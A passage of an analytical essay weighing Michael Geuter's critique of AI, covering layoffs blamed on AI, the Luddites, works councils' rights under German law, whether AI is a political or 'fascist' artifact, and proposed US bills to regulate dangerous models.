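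The models have had more trouble with ordinary office work than their skill at mathematics would suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two that lead the institute's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

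Geuter's statement about care robots also stands, though less firmly than in 2024. He said there were no robots with AI that could feed and wash people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This impressive result makes a washing robot easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that one exists. People being fed or washed may flinch, choke or refuse to be touched, and dropping a person is far more serious than dropping a car part.

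### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Geuter says companies are cutting large numbers of jobs "because of AI", but that this does not mean AI can do the work. His example is the payments company Klarna, which later had to hire many people again.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend.

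We cannot tell whether Geuter is right by counting the reasons companies give for layoffs. Suppose a company dismisses 200 people in customer service and cites AI. A chatbot may now be answering their calls, or sales may have fallen and the directors preferred an explanation that would please investors, or the directors may be betting that a chatbot will be good enough next year. In each case, the count rises by 200. It does not rise if a company quietly stops replacing people who leave, even if software has taken over their work.

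Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is more informative. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted coding agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young people had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that firms that adopted chatbots were not driving the decline. Both results fit Geuter's suspicion that AI gets blamed for cuts it did not cause. But neither study looked at the layoffs in Goldman's count, and the Danish data end in 2024. His claim is plausible for some companies, but nobody has shown how many.

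### If AI does the work

Geuter argues that AI delivers poor results and that people are entitled to decide whether to use it. The charge of empty innovation is part of the first argument. It is still a reasonable suspicion about a firm whose programmers write far more code yet finish hardly any more software, but it makes no sense for a mathematician who now has a proof. If AI keeps improving, anyone who relies on this charge must expect to lose the argument in one field after another.

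The right to decide does not depend on AI failing. The Luddites are a good example. Power looms did eventually work, but that did not make the weavers wrong to object to losing their wages and control over their time. One of Geuter's Bremen slides, after a long passage about power, reads "Und all das rechnet sich nicht einmal", roughly "And none of it even pays". The word "even" suggests that he regards poor returns as an additional point. But a listener who takes it for the main point may think that a successful model settles the matter.

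Someone who believes that AI works can also believe that people should choose. In September, two months before OpenAI published its figures on agents, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI was speeding up the company's research but that people still set the priorities. OpenAI wrote that the decision whether and how to continue towards rapidly self-improving AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". A reader can accept this reasoning while doubting that the company will wait for such choices.

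The choice of whether to adopt AI matters more as AI becomes more capable. A hospital that buys a poor chatbot wastes some money and cancels the contract, but one that buys a very good chatbot may let go the people who knew how to manage without it, and find a few years later that it can't go back. Refusing a more capable chatbot also does more harm, since patients may wait longer for answers they could have had at once.

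## What a democratic choice about AI would require

Geuter comes closest to describing how people might choose a technology, instead of adapting to it, in his account of the Luddites. In Bremen, he said that people tend to picture the Luddites like the Amish, who, as he explained it, often reject modern technology because they see hard work as a moral value. He countered with a passage from Gavin Mueller's 2021 book *Breaking Things at Work*. According to the passage, the Luddites revolted against an industrial society that threatened their way of life, with machines as its chief weapon, and to say they fought machines makes as much sense "as saying a boxer fights against fists". On this reading, the Luddites could accept a machine and still refuse the terms on which its owner wanted to use it.

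### What the Luddites broke

Geuter says the Luddites destroyed hundreds of power looms in 1811 and 1812, and that the Crown then made this a capital crime. That is partly wrong. Parliament passed the law named on his slide, the Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act, to protect knitting and lace machines. The movement began in Nottinghamshire among knitters who broke stocking frames, hand-driven machines that had existed since 1589. Attacks on power looms followed in and around Lancashire in 1812. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears, broke the shearing frames that did the same job.

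The correction strengthens Mueller's case in Nottinghamshire. The knitters had worked on stocking frames for generations, so they can hardly have feared them as something new. They objected to employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that came apart at the seams. They often broke those employers' frames and left other frames alone.

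Mueller's distinction is harder to apply in Yorkshire. The shearing frame replaced the cropper, so objecting to its use was almost the same as objecting to the machine. Even so, people discussed terms for accepting it. The historian E. P. Thompson describes proposals to introduce the machines gradually and find other work for the displaced men, or to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard to support the unemployed. These were practical answers to Geuter's question "Progress for whom?"

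In the summer of 2025, Henk de Vries, who works for Amsterdam's public transport company, made a similar complaint on Facebook. He sarcastically thanked his employer for a new algorithm that drew up impossible rosters, so that he no longer knew where he stood, and for cutting services until he had to stack passengers to fit them into his tram. Boumans (2026) argues in *Effect AI op arbeidsmarkt is een politieke keuze* ("AI's effect on the labour market is a political choice") that his anger was mainly about working conditions. A human planner with the same instructions might have produced the same rosters, and the company could have told the software to keep shifts predictable.

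### Who designs the work and who keeps the gains

Before the factories, Geuter says, merchants supplied the raw materials, but textile workers decided how to do the work. They could set their own hours fairly freely and improved their tools to suit themselves. A weaver who found a way to finish an hour earlier could often keep much of the benefit, which Geuter calls an innovation dividend. This account is somewhat rosy, since many knitters rented their frames from the people they worked for and put in very long days when pay fell. Still, it illustrates his point that workers can lose control over their work, and the benefit of their own improvements, even when they keep their jobs.

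He contrasts this with Taylorism, the management system that the engineer Frederick Taylor developed around 1900. Until then, skilled workers had passed on much of their knowledge by word of mouth, and managers depended on them. Taylor's followers broke the work into small tasks and prescribed one best way to do each. The labour historian Jason Resnikoff makes a similar argument in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, an interview by Checa. He argues that automation made human work more intense and weakened workers' power, while its promoters presented it as inevitable.

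Employers can also use AI as a threat. Geuter says that when an employee asks for more money, the boss can answer that AI will do the job instead. This can work even if the software cannot do the job, as long as the employee believes it might. Geuter asks whether the people Klarna hired after its AI cuts earn as much as their predecessors and whether they feel secure, but he gives no figures. The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on pay up to the end of 2024, so the threat had probably not lowered wages much there, though Denmark has strong unions.

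Detlef Gerst of IG Metall, Germany's largest industrial union, spoke at the same event in Bremen and was less alarmed. In *KI im Betrieb* ("AI in the workplace"), Gerst (2026) described the idea that managers use technology to perfect their control over work as an old assumption, now questionable. The books he cited for that assumption included one by David Noble, the historian on whom Geuter relies. Gerst argued that no machine or plan works perfectly, so companies need employees who can quietly correct them. He doesn't expect most employees to lose control over their work, but he does expect more pressure.

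Gerst also had data from an autumn 2025 IG Metall survey of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a German company, at 2,600 workplaces. AI was in use at 27% of them. Asked about its main effects, 73% of councils said that it made work easier, 32% reported more outside control and surveillance, 20% reported job losses and 4% reported new jobs. Works councils have little reason to exaggerate AI's benefits, so the 73% figure counts against Geuter's gloomier statements. The figures for surveillance and job losses suggest that the shift in power he describes is real at a sizeable minority of workplaces. The same software can save a clerk from tedious typing and also record how fast she works.

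Geuter warns employers that AI will hurt them next, because it makes them dependent on a few American companies, above all Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He compares this to depending on Microsoft's office software, which he says gets much more expensive every year without getting better. Changing supplier to escape a price rise may be easier with AI models than with office software, since several firms sell similar models. Replacing employees who knew how to do the work without AI is harder. Geuter adds that the freedom employees need to solve problems their own way also lets a company change quickly. A team meeting is then enough to make a change that might otherwise require paying an automation supplier hundreds of thousands of euros.

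### AI as a political artifact

Geuter takes his most general statement about power from the researcher Ali Alkhatib. Alkhatib, as quoted by A Working Library, calls AI an ideological project that aims to shift authority and autonomy from individuals to "centralized structures of power". Geuter's German version adds organisations to those who lose autonomy and replaces the centralised structures with monopolies. A large employer may be one of the structures that gain power in Alkhatib's wording, but in Geuter's it is also a victim. For example, a supermarket chain that plans its shifts with rented AI could gain power over its staff while losing some to its supplier.

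Geuter concludes from this definition that AI is a political artifact, a technology whose design itself favours certain relations of power, rather than a technical object that merely has political consequences. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, which also builds on Alkhatib, argues that calling something hype can distract from the political question, because it is a technical claim that a tool cannot do what its sellers promise. Geuter's charge of empty innovation is also a technical claim and can distract in the same way. Alkhatib's objection would hold even for a model that worked perfectly, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not weaken it.

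Defining AI as a project to centralise power does not prove that it has centralised power. Under that definition, a clinic that runs a small, freely available model on its own computer is either not using AI or is a counterexample. Evidence has to come from cases, for example by comparing who could change a staff roster before the software was introduced with who can change it now.

Geuter went further in a 2026 essay that called AI a "fascist artifact". This account of the essay relies on two commentators. The technology site OSnews, which agrees with the essay, quotes Geuter describing AI as "a machine for the creation of epistemic injustice", meaning that it wrongs people by denying their standing as people who know things. In the quoted passage, Geuter argues that AI replaces truth with whatever a technological elite wants, in order to control the population. Geuter sees a likeness to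 fascism in this will to control and in the replacement of debate with belief in a leader.

The other account, flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, is hostile to the essay's conclusion but shares its dislike of the companies. It places the essay in a tradition that goes back to the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose article "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Geuter had also cited in Vienna. Winner distinguished technologies with a political choice built into their design from those that can hardly exist without a certain social order. The famous example of the first kind is the low bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built on Long Island to keep buses, and so poor people, away from the beach. Historians have since disputed the story, partly because buses were banned from those roads anyway. The standard example of the second kind is the atom bomb, which requires a centralised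 state. According to flyingpenguin, Geuter puts AI in the same class as the bomb.

The blog argues that Geuter's claim that AI is fascist by nature refutes itself. Geuter relies on the British management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and cites examples such as military targeting and image models that repeat the racism in their data. But Beer, whom Geuter admires, designed Cybersyn, a central computer system for coordinating Chile's nationalised economy under Salvador Allende. If Cybersyn was socialist because it served socialists, then a system's politics depend on who runs it. In that case AI is not fascist by nature, and people could run it differently.

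This is a good objection to the word "inherently". It is weaker if "system" includes owners, money and data as well as software, which is a natural way to read Beer. Geuter could then condemn the AI industry as it exists without claiming that every possible language model is fascist. The Stanford Social Innovation Review makes roughly this narrower claim when it calls AI an ideological project "as it's currently developed and deployed". The maxim does not support Geuter's claim about intentions, however, because evidence that AI misleads people does not show that somebody built it to control the population.

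The blog's counterexamples are Apertus, a language model from two Swiss public universities, and models from the company Pleias. Their makers trained them on data they had the right to use, and anyone can run such models at home without contacting a supplier. "The model does not need its lab," flyingpenguin writes, "while the bomb always and still needs the state." This answers Geuter's worry about rising prices, because nobody can raise the price of a model a company already has on its own computers.

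The example of Apertus doesn't fully separate AI from the bomb. The blog says the bomb is political because producing it takes secrecy, enormous capital and an industrial base on the scale of a state. Training the most capable models also takes enormous capital, and their makers keep many of the details secret. Apertus shows that a public institution can train a useful model, but not that it can keep up with the richest companies.

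### Whether built-in politics is determinism again

If AI always shifts power to the centre, using it has a fixed effect on society, which sounds like the technological determinism that Geuter rejects. Engeler's June 2026 essay in the newspaper taz, *Denken wie das verbreitete Mittelmaß* ("Thinking like widespread mediocrity"), similarly calls AI incompatible with free societies, and intentionally so. By contrast, the EFF, an American digital rights organisation, regards AI technologies as general-purpose tools and wants regulators to focus on who uses them and how.

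Geuter has a good reply to the charge. Saying that power will shift if we adopt a technology does not imply that we will adopt it. The predicted shift can be a reason to refuse, which people can do only if they have a choice. The more certain the shift is, the more that choice matters. For example, people warn a town that a planned dam will flood the valley because the town can still do something about the dam.

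The reply clears Geuter of treating AI as inevitable, but not of determinism about its effects. It also creates a problem for his use of the Luddites. Mueller's knitters objected to how owners used the frames, and they could have settled for better pay and better stockings. If the politics of AI lay entirely in its design, a works council could not seek a similar settlement.

Winner's article distinguishes technologies that require a political order from those that are only strongly compatible with one. Generative AI probably belongs in the second group. It favours whoever owns the largest data centres, but rules and different ownership can reduce that advantage. On this weaker reading, people can refuse some systems and negotiate about others. tante raised a similar possibility on one of the last slides in Vienna. After asking which political values people's mental tools contain, tante asked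 whether we want to rebuild them.

### Rules that leave room for a no

Gerst told the Bremen audience that people neither want to nor can do without progress, so they should assess its consequences and design it responsibly. His first step for introducing AI is to ask what AI should help with, but a company that starts with that question has already partly decided to use AI. Gerst also reported from seminars with works councils that offices mostly use language models without a specific goal, which is close to what Geuter means by empty innovation.

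Gerst compares the opportunities and risks of three systems, one of which ranks job applications. This system may save time and stop recruiters from favouring people they like, but it may also discriminate or overlook good candidates. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out what the company could do without AI, such as giving two people an extra afternoon to read the applications. It also doesn't show that the company saves the time while the applicants bear the risk. Without both pieces of information, no one can fairly say that the benefits outweigh the risks.

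Some rules about risk don't take deployment for granted. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work. An assessment can also end in a refusal if it comes before the purchase. Geuter's criticism applies to assessments that can only approve a system, with or without safeguards.

Geuter showed a slide in Vienna that read "Transparency without power is bullshit (and even harmful)". He gave no reasons on the slide, but the case of the Amsterdam tram driver suggests some. If the company published the whole rostering algorithm, De Vries would know exactly why his shifts were impossible, but he would still have to work them. The company could also point to its openness whenever he complained, which may be the harm Geuter has in mind.

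German labour law gives works councils both information about new workplace technology and some power over it. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, employers must inform the council about technical systems they plan to introduce and discuss the consequences with it. Section 87 goes further by requiring the council's agreement if a system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Much office software records what its users do, so this right covers many AI systems. But the right concerns surveillance, so a council cannot use it to reject a system simply because nobody needs it.

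Works councils need more than formal rights. In the IG Metall survey, 45% of them said they had little or no part in carrying out projects to transform their company, and only 11% said they were fully involved. Lecture slides from the Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM, a joint office of IG Metall and the university in Bochum, quote an employee representative who suspected that the company already had a lot of AI: "We just don't know it." A council in that position needs transparency before it can use any power, and it also needs time and expertise. Based on interviews with worker representatives, HIIG (2023), an internet research institute in Berlin, warns that complex systems can overburden them and so undermine their say.

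A works council also represents only employees. At a hospital, patients may want a chatbot that the staff dislike, or the reverse, and neither group pays the whole bill. A democratic decision would have to include patients and the elected politicians who fund the hospital. It would also have to be reversible, so the hospital would need a contract it can end and enough trained staff to manage without the chatbot.

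Geuter does not set out such a procedure. His concrete proposals mostly concern the problems that AI is supposed to solve, such as better working conditions in care and a rebuilt energy system. He recommends that employers give staff more autonomy. His PROKLA article and the Vienna and Bremen talks propose no law or public authority for AI. In the opening of the Surplus interview, Geuter says that democracy, to him, means working together for better solutions. According to the magazine, he also explains how to hold technology companies responsible and how democracies can still shape AI, but only registered readers can access that part. His critic at flyingpenguin is more specific and calls for publicly owned computing power and workers' control over deployment. Theresa Züger, an AI researcher whom Bergt (2026) interviewed in *Das Hauptproblem ist die Verantwortungslosigkeit* ("The main problem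 is irresponsibility"), wants AI that serves the common good. Both ideas assume that people can change AI's politics, so they fit the weaker reading of Geuter better than the "fascist artifact" reading.

### When others do not refuse

A reader commenting on the OSnews article objected that the Luddites lost because human labour could not compete, and that competition will replace bosses who resist AI with bosses who embrace it. This is a serious objection to a single company refusing to use AI. Suppose two firms translate instruction manuals, and one halves its prices by using AI that does the work well. The other is unlikely to survive if it refuses to use AI in order to protect its translators' autonomy.

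If the AI does not work well, a firm that abstains saves money and may even attract customers. In PROKLA, Geuter cites an experiment in which people rated the same product worse when told it contained AI. But few customers will pay double for a manual because a person translated it, so the appeal to customers is probably small where AI is good and cheap.

Companies can more easily accept a limit when it also binds their competitors. In 1847, for example, Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours, a cut no mill owner could easily have made alone. The economist Nassau Senior had warned that shorter hours would destroy the mills' profits, yet British textile exports kept growing for decades. This doesn't prove that every limit is affordable, since British mills had a large lead over foreign ones.

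The problem is harder between countries, but how much harder depends on the sector. German care homes, schools, courts and town halls do not compete with Chinese ones, so Germany could decide slowly about AI there without losing exports, though it might forgo real improvements. A software company or an army has much less freedom to wait. Geuter's best-known examples, care and public administration, come from sectors sheltered from foreign competition, which makes his argument look easier than it is elsewhere.

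In September 2026, the leaders of AI companies called for slower development. This debate tests Geuter's argument but does not express his views, because his talks and his Surplus interview all came earlier. Lagozinski (2026) reported in *Entschleunigung mit Hintergedanken* ("Slowing down with ulterior motives") that experts suspected the companies' motives were not altruistic. Whatever the motives, a pace set by a few chief executives would not be a democratic choice.

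Within a week of the agreement, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's said that safety work need not wait for one. The case shows that the race is partly a product of law. Legislators wrote the rules that require companies to compete, usually for good reasons, and they can add exceptions.

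Geuter distrusts the fears behind such calls. He finds it absurd that the companies warning that AI may subjugate humanity keep building larger systems. He writes in PROKLA that those who predict doom and those who predict salvation mostly agree that AI is the greatest innovation in decades. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, in *Creating certainty where there is none*, likewise find that influential commentators make assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. For example, a debate about care homes can seem trivial if superintelligence is always said to be about to arrive.

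But the shared premise may still be true, and it looks much more plausible after the mathematics of 2026 than it did in 2024. People who accept it can also draw opposite conclusions, since those who expect salvation want AI sooner while those who expect disaster may want a law to stop it. Fear of dangerous models has already led members of the US Congress to propose such laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how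 fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills would make it a matter of law whether dangerous models can be released, which is more than Geuter's own texts propose. They would not cover a hospital's decision to use a safe model. A manager could still use a model that had passed every evaluation to help refuse a nurse a pay rise, and Congress would have to look at labour law as well to address that. An American regulator also cannot stop a laboratory in China from training a model, so for the most dangerous systems a national law would eventually need to be accompanied by an international agreement.
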